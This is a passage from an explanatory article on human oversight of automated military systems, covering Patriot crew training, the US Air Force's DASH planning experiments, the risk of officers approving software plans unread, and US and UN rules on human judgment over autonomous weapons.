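For Patriot, it makes even less sense to blame only training or only automation. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had been a technical reviewer of Chinnis and colleagues' report, later led the Army's study of how crews worked with Patriot. He criticized both how the Army had automated the system and the routine drills it treated as training. Bainbridge's argument links the two problems, because the more a system does by itself, the more deliberate practice its crew needs to question it. An army that buys automation to save on people and training will probably not provide that practice.

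### Faster advice, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH, in which officers managed simulated air battles with and without help from software. The DASH software proposed whole plans, such as which aircraft should attack a target and which should support them, while SAGE mostly showed an officer where an interception could happen.

Major General Robert Claude said that in an early trial the software produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans would have worked. The Air Force reported that in a later trial 97 percent of the best program's plans were workable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made without it, which took them around 19 minutes.

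These large differences count against any general claim that officers plan better than software. But they measure the quality of plans, not whether an officer would catch the bad ones. If 97 percent of the plans are sound, an officer who approves 100 without reading them will approve about three bad ones. To do better, the officer has to find those three without rejecting too many of the others. Producing ten plans in ten seconds helps with that only if the officer gets some of the saved time to examine them.

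Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect machines to speed up observation, analysis and action, while decisions still involve a person because they require judgment. Commanders could then have more time to think, or less if the enemy also speeds up or headquarters demands more decisions.

In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, warns that a human supervisor may be merely "ornamental". Bode notes that the supervisor may have only a short time to veto an attack. People also tend to defer to automated advice, especially under pressure, and a rule that covers only the final approval does not address choices that designers made much earlier.

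Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that criticisms of one kind of military system often do not apply to another. Software that recommends a plan leaves the decision to an officer, as SAGE did, whereas Patriot in automatic mode fired unless its crew stopped it.

### Rules on human judgment

American policy allows both arrangements. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which would cover SAGE's interceptors and probably BOMARC.

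The directive also allows weapons that select targets themselves while an operator supervises and can stop them. Such weapons do not need the senior review required for other autonomous weapons if they defend bases or ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. This exception is understandable because a person may be too slow to stop a salvo of missiles, but it covers the conditions in which Patriot crews had the least time to notice a mistake.

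International rules are at an earlier stage. "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. A rule that only required a human operator would have allowed the attack on Flight 655, because a captain ordered it. To protect the operator's real control, the rules would also have to cover what the operator can see, how long they have to act, and what the weapon does if they do nothing.
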